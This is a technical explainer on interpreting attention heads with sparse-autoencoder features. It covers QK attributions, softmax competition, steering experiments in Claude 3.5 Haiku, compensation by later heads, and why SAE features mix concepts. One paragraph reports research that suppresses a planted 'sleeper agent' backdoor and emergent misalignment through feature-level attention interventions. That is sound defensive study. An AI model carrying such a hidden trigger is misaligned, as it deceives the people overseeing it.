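Even a score with every contribution correctly measured does not determine how much attention a token gets. In the worked example of a QK attribution, the score was 4.0, and the largest pair, A–C, contributed 3.0 of it. Suppose there is just one other key:

| Score of the other key | Attention at a score of 4.0 | Attention without A–C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
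| 4 | 50% | 5% |
| 7 | 5% | 0.2% |

The QK attribution is identical in all three rows. Removing A–C lowers the token's share of attention by 45 percentage points when the other key scores 1 or 4, but only by about 5 when the other key scores 7, because the head was hardly attending to the token anyway.

A contribution that is equal for all keys has no effect on the attention pattern. Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies each $e^{s}$ by $e^{c}$, which cancels when the softmax divides by the total. If a feature for French text is equally active on every token of a French document, a pair that matches French with French could have the largest table entry for every key, but it would not explain why the head attends more to one token than another.

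The softmax does preserve differences between scores. For two key positions $j$ and $m$,

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im} = \sum_{p,q} a_{ip}\,(a_{jq}-a_{mq})\,w_{pq} + \dots,$$

where the dots stand for the bias and error terms. (With normalisation or rotation, each activation or coefficient takes its corrected value for that position.) A table of these differences would explain why the head prefers $j$ to $m$, and anything shared by both keys would drop out. The difficulty is choosing $m$, since a long prompt has thousands of candidates. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for every key, including the negative contributions that keep attention away from it. They have no automatic way to find the negative contributions that matter, so they look for them by hand.

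Competition also lets a head follow rules that no single-key table can express. Luger and colleagues give the example "attend to A if present, otherwise B", which a head can implement by giving A a higher score. Say A scores 8, B scores 4 and twenty other tokens score 0. With A in the text, B gets about 2% of the attention. Without A, it gets 73%. B's score and its QK attribution are the same in both cases, and no row of that attribution includes A. Luger and colleagues would like to know how often heads use such priority rules, which they could not have seen because they studied only one query and one key at a time.

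Varying the input can reveal conditions that the tables don't show. Claude 3.5 Haiku splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second token to the first. QK attributions for individual years pair a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1", which suggests that the head handles all such years. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

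### What Liu and Deng tested

Liu and Deng simulated a softmax over the whole dictionary to try to account for competition without using any text. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it puts over 95% of its simulated attention on ten keys. They call a feature a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten query features that attend to it most give it an average of more than 25% of their simulated attention.

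Averaged over layers, query specialists made up 40% of the features in Gemma 2 2B, 54% in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Key hubs were much rarer, at 3%, 6% and 1%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the simulated softmax treats each key as a token with a single feature. In a real text, many features are active at each token and their contributions add up. The number of keys is also unrealistic. With about 16,000 keys, the ten highest keys, if tied, must score about 10.4 above all the others to receive 95% of the attention between them, compared with 7.5 in a text of 1,000 tokens. Liu and Deng acknowledge that this makes their criterion strict, and suggest that it may partly explain the lower figures for Llama, whose dictionary is twice as large.

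The normalisation has the opposite effect, because it gives each feature the length of a whole token's vector. If a feature supplied only a quarter of that length at the query and its partner a quarter at the key, the pair would contribute one sixteenth of its simulated score, and a lead of 10.4 would shrink to 0.65. The scores also omit rotation, although Llama 3.1 8B uses rotary embeddings, as *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) explains. "Specialist" is therefore best understood as a description of the weights, and it may not carry over to real text.

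Liu and Deng tested this by ablating features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For up to 100 specialists or hubs in each tested layer, they set the feature's activation to zero on the text where it was most active. As a control, they ablated another feature that was active at the same token and had a direction of almost the same length, but was neither a specialist nor a hub in any head. In each case they measured attention in the head where the weights predicted the strongest effect. The ranges below cover all the tested layers of both models.

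| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect measured | Change in the token's attention pattern (KL divergence) | Change in average attention from later tokens |
| Median effect of the selected features | 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.0001 to 0.0029 |
| Median effect of the matched features | 0.00004 to 0.0017 | 0.00001 to 0.0002 |
| Median ratio within matched pairs | 43 to 2161 | 9 to 37 |
| Pairs in which the selected feature had the larger effect | 93% to 100% | 88% to 98% |

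KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a head splits its attention equally between two tokens, a divergence of 0.010 corresponds to a shift to 57% and 43%, and a divergence of 0.246 corresponds to a shift to 81% and 19%. So removing a single query specialist can have a modest or a large effect on where the head attends. The very high ratios arise partly because removing the matched features has so little effect.

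The evidence for key hubs is weaker. A change of 0.001 in average attention is tiny, though the average typically covers 50 to 80 later tokens and could hide a larger change at one of them. The published medians also give only the size of the change, so they can't show whether attention to the token usually fell when the hub was removed, as we would expect from the weights.

These results are good evidence that weights can identify individual features that influence a given head, at least on texts where those features are strongly active. They don't validate the feature pairs, because the weights predict that a query specialist directs attention to ten particular key features, and the ablation only measures whether the attention pattern changes. The ablation would count as a success even if the attention had been on tokens with none of those ten features.

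The attention measurements also do not show that attention affects the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues explain why attention can change without changing the predictions. When a score changes, the head's output changes in proportion to the difference between what the head would move from that key and the average of what it already moves. If two tokens carry the same information for the head, shifting attention between them changes nothing downstream.

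Liu and Deng also asked whether features with a clear token meaning matter more in attention. They counted a feature's meaning as clear if the ten output tokens it promotes most were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its influence was concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models passed this test. In most Gemma layers, and in the later layers of Llama, features that failed tended to have larger attention scores, especially among the highest-scoring features. The pattern reversed in Llama's early layers, where features tied to particular input tokens could score higher than the rest. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably throughout.

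This comparison sums each feature's ten largest pre-softmax scores, so it includes any constant that a query feature adds to all keys, which would cancel in real attention. Failing the test also doesn't make a feature meaningless. For example, a feature for the names of aunts could fail because it promotes many names with different spellings. But if the pattern holds, many features near the top of a feature-pair table will be hard to interpret from the output tokens they promote most.

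## Which feature-pair explanations have been tested by intervention?

The published tests of feature-pair explanations come mostly from Anthropic and cover a handful of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Liu and Deng used ablations to test single features.

The expansion of the score is exact, so removing a pair's contribution must change the score by that amount. Experiments are useful for testing whether the attention moves, whether the model's answer changes, and whether the new answer fits the feature labels, which the algebra doesn't determine.

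These experiments usually steer a feature on one side, which changes every pair that contains it. In the worked example of a QK attribution, removing feature A from the query removes both A–C (3.0) and A–D (−1.2), so the total contribution of the feature pairs drops by 1.8. To isolate A–C, a researcher would have to remove A alone, then C alone, then both. The separate drops of 1.8 and 3.4 add up to 5.2, which is 3.0 more than the joint drop of 2.2, and this difference is the contribution of A–C. None of the experiments below includes this comparison, so each tests a whole row or column of the table of feature pairs at once.

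### Repeating a name

In the aunt prompt, the QK attributions of the heads that move "Sally" to the second "Aunt" suggest that these heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested the more specific tendency. They chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features of the "Sally" token only in the input to those heads' QK circuits, leaving the vector unchanged for the rest of the model. Removing the features made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for an aunt.

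The model still predicted an aunt's name and lost only the information about which one, as we would expect if the heads find the earlier name. A cruder intervention might have produced an unrelated word. The experiment did not test the earlier step, in which other heads mark "Sally" as following "Aunt".

One feature pair is rarely the whole explanation, as an example with a longer name shows. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query-side "Mary" features interact with key-side features for "the token after 'Mary'". Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features on the two sides interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. If a single axis produced this result, as one seems to for the groups of four in the Gemma tables, the cross terms would be about as large as the two main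 interactions. Kamath and colleagues call even this two-part account a dramatic oversimplification, and they report no steering experiment on it.

### Finding an opposite

Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (the opposite of "small" is) with "grand". An earlier attribution graph had shown features for "small" feeding into features for "large", and the Anthropic team had guessed that special attention heads invert the meaning. Head loadings confirmed that a limited group of heads carries the influence from the "small" features to the "large" features. Features for "opposite" on the query side and for adjectives on the key side contribute to these heads' attention.

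When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features, the prediction of "grand" weakened and the model began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Here too the error fits the explanation, since the model kept the topic of smallness but lost the instruction to reverse it. Inhibiting the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect on the predictions. This is the only one of the four Haiku cases in which they report steering both sides of the pair, though separately.

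### Choosing the right option

The third prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The heads responsible for this respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. This feature interacts with the query-side bias, which gives the heads a constant tendency to attend to correct answers. It also interacts with a query feature that Luger and colleagues describe as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question".

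Kamath and colleagues steered the "correct answer" feature down on the tokens of option B. In two other versions, they also added it to the tokens of option A or option C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. But changing the key feature changes its interactions with the bias and with the multiple-choice feature at the same time, so the experiments can't show how much each interaction contributes.

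The explanation also doesn't cover how the model came to mark 1945 as correct, only how it finds the marked option. Kamath and colleagues traced the mark to features for 1945 in the context of the war's end, and to features for the end of World War II in the question. They could not trace it further because reconstruction error hid the inputs from other tokens.

### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

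Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Each feature was active in only one of the two prompts, but both received strong input from the "banana" token through largely the same generic noun features and banana features. The slight differences in input didn't explain why one prompt activated the "plausible" feature and the other the "discordant" one. An attribution graph that lists only features and the strength of their connections therefore omits the step that determines which of the two activates.

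The difference lay in the heads that carried the information. In the yellow prompt, a group that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attended from the color to "banana". In the red prompt, a different group, the discordance heads, did so. The OV circuits of the first group turn features of the banana into "plausible property", and those of the second turn them into "discordant statement". The same input can therefore lead to opposite answers, depending on which heads move it. The color affects the answer by determining which heads attend, through these pairs:

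| Query feature and key feature | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| yellow, banana | raises it | lowers it |
| red, banana | lowers it | raises it |

To test this, Kamath and colleagues added one "red" feature and reduced one "yellow" feature in the query-side input to both groups of heads on the yellow prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even with moderate steering. This is the most demanding of the four tests because the explanation predicted opposite changes in the two groups of heads as well as the new answer.

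Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. For example, the size of the answer is enough to reject 24 × 4 = 1023331.

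The same heads also seem to judge whether sums are correct. Haiku accepts 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", a query feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacts with the features for "5" or "6", and the signs of these interactions follow the pattern in the table. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model worked out the sum before comparing. This evidence is observational, since no steering experiment was run for the arithmetic case.

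The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ provide a further check that doesn't depend on the SAE dictionary. A positive eigenvalue means that some direction scores positively when it appears at both positions, so a match attracts attention. The eigenvalues tended to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. This supports the general idea that these heads detect matches and mismatches, but it can't confirm the particular features.

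### A rhyme and an item that does not belong

Luger and colleagues found an induction head that matches sounds. In one poem, it attends from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so the head could not be repeating an earlier sequence. The leading feature pair joins a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line to a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". Luger and colleagues report no intervention that tests the rhyme explanation, which is plausible but rests on attention patterns and attributions.

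They did test their next case extensively, although they changed the text rather than the features. The attention head mostly links places, along with some people and teams. Its attention looked arbitrary at first: it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. They found a pattern using made-up sentences. The head attends from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

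They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, when one is foreign. In 98% of cases, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. If the head had no preference among the five cities, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's weights show how this happens. Luger and colleagues used short standard sentences to compute a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, then subtracted the average from each set. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the cities' keys averaged −0.47 for its own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's query and key matrices act, a country and its own cities are mildly similar, at +0.17. The head therefore reverses the sign of the similarity, which they call same-set suppression.

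The foreign city seems to get the most attention because the head lowers the scores of the local cities. If the four local cities each score 2 points lower than the foreign one, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention that the five cities share, even when nothing about it raises its own score. A QK attribution for the foreign city alone would largely miss this suppression.

Luger and colleagues also tried to explain an odd example from ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest pair joins an Ivory Coast feature at the query to a Zambian feature at the key. An earlier head had put the Zambian feature there after attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places and measured the attention to "a":

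| Place named | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Same-set suppression predicts the drop for Zambia and Lusaka. The last row fits this explanation less well, because a typical foreign country gets less than a third of the attention that Ivory Coast does. Something specific to Ivory Coast must account for much of the original 0.87. The leading pair also contributes positively, whereas the country–city measurements showed only suppression. Luger and colleagues subtracted averages from those vectors, which might explain the difference.

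Luger and colleagues say they only partially understand the head, mainly because of how it behaves on ordinary text. Some of its strongest examples don't involve places. Others show attention among places in the same region, with no odd one out, and many are hard to classify. The direction of attention also varies. In the made-up sentences the head attends to the item that doesn't belong, but in the Zambian passage it attends from that item. The researchers think they have identified one part of what the head does with places, but they can't cleanly separate it from the rest. By contrast, they could sort most of another head's examples into attention within line breaks, within years or within split words.

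### Chosen prompts and strong steering

The evidence covers few prompts, which the researchers chose deliberately. The induction, antonym and multiple-choice prompts came from Anthropic's earlier work, which had left the team with open questions and, in two cases, a hypothesis. Neither Kamath and colleagues nor Luger and colleagues report how often the method would succeed on a random sample of prompts or heads. Such a sample is feasible, at least for single features, since Liu and Deng ran 35 sets of ablations. A comparable test of feature-pair tables would draw heads and positions at random, predict from each table which feature matters, and count how often steering confirms the prediction.

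Kamath and colleagues report that the induction and antonym answers change when they steer the features "negatively". SAE activations are never negative, so any scale below zero gives the head an input that ordinary text would not produce. A change of answer at such a scale shows that the feature can control the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the feature's usual activation causes it.

### Compensation by later heads

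Kamath and colleagues had to steer a surprisingly large number of heads in the aunt prompt. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gave this kind of compensation its name and measured it in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, the researchers replaced one layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured the change in the logit (the score before the final softmax) of the model's preferred next token. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18 in this way, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit,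 also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant, and suggest that more important components may be more robust to ablation. They leave open whether the same is true of features.

Their experiments removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families, on general text, and found compensation. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit after ablating the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

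Some of this compensation happens without any other head. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to this effect. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns, as Kamath and colleagues did, would not prevent this effect or stop the MLP layers from responding.

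A failed steering experiment is hard to interpret because the explanation may be correct and the model may have compensated for the intervention. Compensation is less of a problem when steering succeeds. But if researchers overcome it by steering more heads, they also disturb more of the model, so the result is less specific to the proposed mechanism.

The ablation method can also change the conclusion. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a post on LessWrong, describes an induction-like feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a circuit with one head and one feature. Setting the output to its average instead raised the activation by 7%. The pattern held for three SAEs trained from different random starts, though the author cautions against relying on the exact sizes of the effects.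 Zeroing a head also removes any constant output it provides on all text, so the 57% drop may be a poor measure of what the head does for induction in particular. The problem should be smaller for sparse features, since a rarely active feature has an average close to zero.

### Tests on open models

The closest result to a replication involves antonyms. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate that could close completely to every attention link in GPT-2, then trained the model to close as many gates as possible while predicting text almost as well as before. Only 0.22% of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

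On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five links in late layers accounted for 80% of the influence of "large" features on the prediction "small". In the original GPT-2, the same share involved more than forty heads. When the method is applied to an ordinary model, as it usually is, each table may therefore be readable, but there may be too many tables to give a simple explanation.

Draye and colleagues say that their results agree with those of Kamath and colleagues. In both Claude and the sparse GPT-2, features for "opposite" help to direct attention to the adjective. But the "opposite" features that Kamath and colleagues steered in Claude were on the query side, while in the sparse GPT-2 such features act on the key side, and the query depends mainly on features for bracketed tokens. Draye and colleagues also traced influence without steering the features, and their training may have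 reorganised the model. Their results therefore support the general idea more than they replicate the experiment.

The correctness heads also have some independent support. Kamath and colleagues cite work that found "consistency heads" in the early and middle layers of open models. That work used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if the signal along each connection were replaced.

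In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues intervene on attention at the level of features in models made to misbehave for research. In TinyStories-33M, a small model, they report completely suppressing a hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour, and in 20% of cases the model produced its original text word for word. In models with emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow harmful task), intervening through the QK circuit gave close to 40% more control than conventional steering. These results show that feature-level changes to attention scores can have large effects on behaviour in models other than Claude. They are weaker evidence for any particular explanation of why a head attends where it does, because intervening on a feature can change a behaviour that the feature didn't cause.

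## Why do learned features still respond to unrelated concepts?

An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely, so training favours a feature that mixes two concepts whenever it gives a lower loss than two separate features. This is most likely when the dictionary has fewer features than the model has concepts, or when two concepts often occur together.

### When merging is cheaper

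Suppose a dictionary has room for only two features, but the model tracks three concepts: legal terms on 5% of tokens, Latin phrases on 4% and program code on 10%. Legal terms and Latin occur together on 3% of tokens. Each concept has its own perpendicular direction and a strength of 1 when present, and each feature is either fully on or off. The SAE can leave out one concept or merge two:

| Features in the dictionary | Tokens with an error of 1 | Average squared error |
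|---|---|---|
| Latin, code | all legal terms (5%) | 0.05 |
| Legal terms, code | all Latin (4%) | 0.04 |
| Legal terms with Latin, code | legal terms or Latin alone (2% + 1%) | 0.03 |

The merged feature gives the smallest error. A real feature can also be partly active, which lowers the error of the merged option further.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses toy models of this kind. In the three-concept case, merging legal terms with Latin is better than leaving out legal terms if Latin appears more often with legal terms than without them. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello stress that this condition depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on their correlation. For example, two unrelated concepts that each appear on 60% of tokens would occur together on 36%, while each would appear without the other on only 24%, so merging could be better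 even though the correlation is zero. The distinction matters less for rare concepts, which are very unlikely to occur together that often by chance. If two concepts each occur on 1% of tokens, merging becomes the better option at a correlation of about 0.5.

Merging concepts can also lower the loss even when the dictionary has enough features to represent them separately. If two perpendicular concepts are both present at strength 1, two separate features need activations of 1 and 1, which add 2λ to the original SAE loss. A single feature pointing midway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. In designs that fix the number of active features, merging means one feature is active instead of two, so the SAE can use another feature to reduce the error elsewhere.

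Mencattini and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rate, distortion and polysemanticity. The rate is the average number of active features per token, and the distortion is the average squared reconstruction error. A feature's polysemanticity is one minus the squared cosine similarity between its direction and the nearest concept's, so a feature midway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5. They prove that requiring lower polysemanticity can never reduce an SAE's minimum rate or distortion. This follows from the definitions, because an extra constraint can't improve an optimum.

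Their more informative result is that, in the toy model, the rate (active features) and distortion (error) of an SAE with no polysemantic features always add up to the average number of concepts present. If that number is 20, an SAE with 15 active features has an error of 5. A feature that covers two concepts can lower this total because it removes two units of error while adding only one active feature.

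The proof of this second result assumes that concepts have perpendicular directions, so mixed features can arise in a dictionary even when the model stores its concepts without overlap. Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions must overlap, and found the same trade-off. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so the trade-off can't be measured directly in one.

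Overlapping directions cause a further problem, which a large dictionary does not solve. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three concepts in two dimensions. The first concept has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. When their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, an optimal SAE with three features gives activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest concept has a lower activation than the weakest, and the third has none. The error term does not show the loss, because the model's vector contains only the difference of 0.2 along the second dimension and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs recover the concepts fully in the limit where concepts are so rare that two hardly ever occur together.

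### A mixed feature in a table

Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular concept directions of length one, and suppose the dictionary covers both with a single feature in the direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. A head links the concepts to some key with strengths of +0.8 and −0.6, so $a$ at the query position attracts attention to that key and $b$ reduces it. The table entry for the mixed feature is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.6}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.14,$$

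which suggests that the feature hardly matters to the head. If $a$ is present alone at strength 1, the feature's activation is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ and its contribution to the score is 0.71 × 0.14 = 0.1. The rest of the vector, $(a-b)/2$, falls into the reconstruction error and contributes (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7.

| Concepts present | Credited to the feature | Credited to the error | True contribution |
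|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ alone | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| $b$ alone | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The feature gets the same small positive credit whether the head is attracted or repelled. A QK attribution that lists error terms, like Kamath and colleagues', would at least show a large unexplained contribution in the first two rows. A table of weights would show only 0.14 because it has no error column.

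When $a$ is present alone, steering by removing the feature lowers the score by only 0.1, so a researcher might wrongly infer that the head ignores whatever the feature represents.

The size of the error depends on how differently the head treats the two concepts. If the strengths were +0.8 and +0.6, the table entry would be 0.99, and the error with $a$ alone would be only 0.1. The table would then describe the head almost correctly, though a label that named only $a$ would still be incomplete. If the key feature also mixes two concepts, a single entry combines four separate links.

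### Splitting, absorption and sharding

Larger dictionaries can represent more concepts, but their extra features often divide concepts that were already covered. In this feature splitting, separate features for French law, French poetry and French recipes might replace a single feature for French. If a head attends to all French text, the table lists this one fact as three rows. On a given prompt, only the recipe feature may be active, and its label makes the head seem more specialised than it is.

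Splitting also can't separate every pair of concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and ask which sets an SAE can pick out. A feature in a standard ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so a group of features that must all be active can isolate a concept surrounded by others. But if the examples of one concept surround those of another, no such group can select the outer concept without including the inner one. Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for hierarchies, where a specific concept has to be separated from the rest of its parent category. Their theorems concern which separations are possible, and training may not find the features that achieve them.

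Feature absorption affects features for general concepts. For example, a feature for words beginning with P may stay inactive on "Paris" because the "Paris" feature already encodes the first letter. Since "Paris" always begins with P, this uses one fewer active feature without reducing accuracy. A QK attribution for a head that attends to words beginning with P would then list the "Paris" feature first, even though the head attends to the word because of its first letter.

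In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a third pattern they call feature sharding, in which two features have similar directions but are active in different contexts. For instance, a dictionary might have one feature for color in descriptions of people and another for color elsewhere.

Zhang and Wang's main example is a pair of features from an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model. One feature is active on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in a test text the features were active on 316 and 57 tokens, and only 7 tokens activated both. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the residual stream in 18 short prompts where neither feature was active, such as "Her stated" and "His ultimate". Both additions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising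 its logit by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. Control directions had much less effect.

This is good evidence that the two features have similar effects in that setting, but the researchers found the word "aim" by exploration before fixing the prompts. It is also unclear how common sharding is. Among pairs of features with similar directions, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions, but so were 80% of pairs with dissimilar directions. Separate positions are therefore normal and can't establish sharding on their own.

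Two features with identical directions would have identical rows in a table of weights, so the table would again list the same fact twice. On a given prompt, usually only one of the two features would be active. Its label would describe the context as well as the concept, even though the head might respond only to the concept.

### Different dictionaries, different features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations often find different features, though they should find the same ones if they recovered the model's own units. According to Zhang and Wang, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

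The share of features that are stable across random seeds depends heavily on the SAE's sparsity setting. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at a setting of 64, about 56% at 128, and almost none at 256, the setting that allows the most active features. Six statistics computed from a single SAE predicted which features would be stable fairly well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A researcher could therefore flag features that may be unstable without training a second SAE.

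*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generally become more stable in later layers. It also warns that an unstable feature can have a plausible explanation, so a convincing label isn't evidence that another SAE would find the same feature.

Two dictionaries can contain different features and still reconstruct the same activations. In the example above, one SAE might learn $a$ and $b$ as separate features, and another might learn $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. For the same head and key, the first gives table entries of 0.8 and −0.6, and the second gives 0.14 and 0.99. When $a$ is present alone, both give a total of 0.8, but the first attributes all of it to one feature, while the second attributes 0.1 to one and 0.7 to the other. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between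 them.

On the related question of dictionary size, Zhang and Wang cite Leask and colleagues, who found evidence that SAE features are neither unique, nor complete, nor indivisible.

Finding the same feature in SAEs trained with different seeds is reassuring, but it does not rule out that the feature mixes unrelated concepts. If two concepts merge because they often occur together in the training text, SAEs trained on that text will tend to merge them whatever the seed.

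### Are the most active features the most mixed?

Strongly active features tend to rank highest in a QK attribution. Zhang and Wang tested whether these features are harder to describe. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on a token.

For each sampled feature, a language model wrote a short label from the 20 texts on which the feature was most active. Using only that label, the model then ranked three other excerpts, with high, medium and low activation, by how active the feature was on each. Random guessing would give the correct order one time in six. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. Accuracy was lower for the dominant quarter in 65% of the SAEs.

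The difference is statistically clear, but at 2.3 percentage points it would hardly change how anyone reads a table. In both groups, the label failed to predict the order more than a third of the time, which matters more than the difference between them.

Dominant features were also more often redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a feature in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

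The ranking effect was not significant for JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature is active only above a learned threshold. Gemma Scope uses this type, so the result may not apply to the Gemma tables. Zhang and Wang think their JumpReLU SAEs were too dense to show the effect, with a median of 691 active features per token. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) examined two Gemma Scope SAEs that had only 116 and 93 active features per token.

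Zhang and Wang's other evidence on this point is mixed. On artificial data with controlled sparsity, JumpReLU had the strongest effect of any type. Among Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, 75% had lower scores for dominant features, but this figure includes differences of any size. For SAEs on three larger Qwen3 models, the share was 42% to 50%, about what we would expect with no effect.

The artificial data also give more direct evidence of mixing, because the true concepts are known. Every SAE had at least twice as many features as the 128 concepts, enough for each concept to have its own. Yet the most dominant features had a correlation of 0.62 with the presence of either of two concepts, compared with 0.45 for a single concept and 0.14 for two concepts together. These features therefore behaved more like a feature for "legal terms or Latin" than a feature for either one.

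### A mixed feature or a poor label?

A low ranking score can mean that the feature is polysemantic or that its label is bad. A new dictionary is unnecessary if the label is the only problem, but a better label can't separate concepts that share a direction.

Automatic labels usually come from the texts on which a feature is most active. If a second concept activates the feature less strongly, the labelling model may never be shown it. Testing the label on random text may also miss the error. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and activates on about one token in 10,000. A random sample will probably contain neither, so a label that mentions only Socrates would correctly predict no activation and get a perfect score, even though it is wrong.

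When Zhang and Wang raised the label limit from 15 words to 60 on 28 SAEs, overall accuracy rose from 57% to 60%, but the accuracy gap between dominant and other features stayed between 4 and 5 points. Brevity is therefore unlikely to cause the gap. However, the longer labels came from the same 20 texts, so they couldn't mention concepts absent from those texts.

Another remedy is to allow a feature more than one description, as the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) can do. The method also measures how polysemantic a feature is separately from how good its descriptions are. *NeuronScope* (2026) does something similar for neurons. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the partial explanations formed several distinct clusters, which a single label would have hidden.

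A unit that detects only one thing can also be mistaken for a polysemantic one. For example, a unit that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers looks polysemantic if we label it by meaning, but it may just detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tests this in neurons by comparing their activation on two senses of the same word. An SAE feature whose examples have no common topic may likewise be detecting a word they share.

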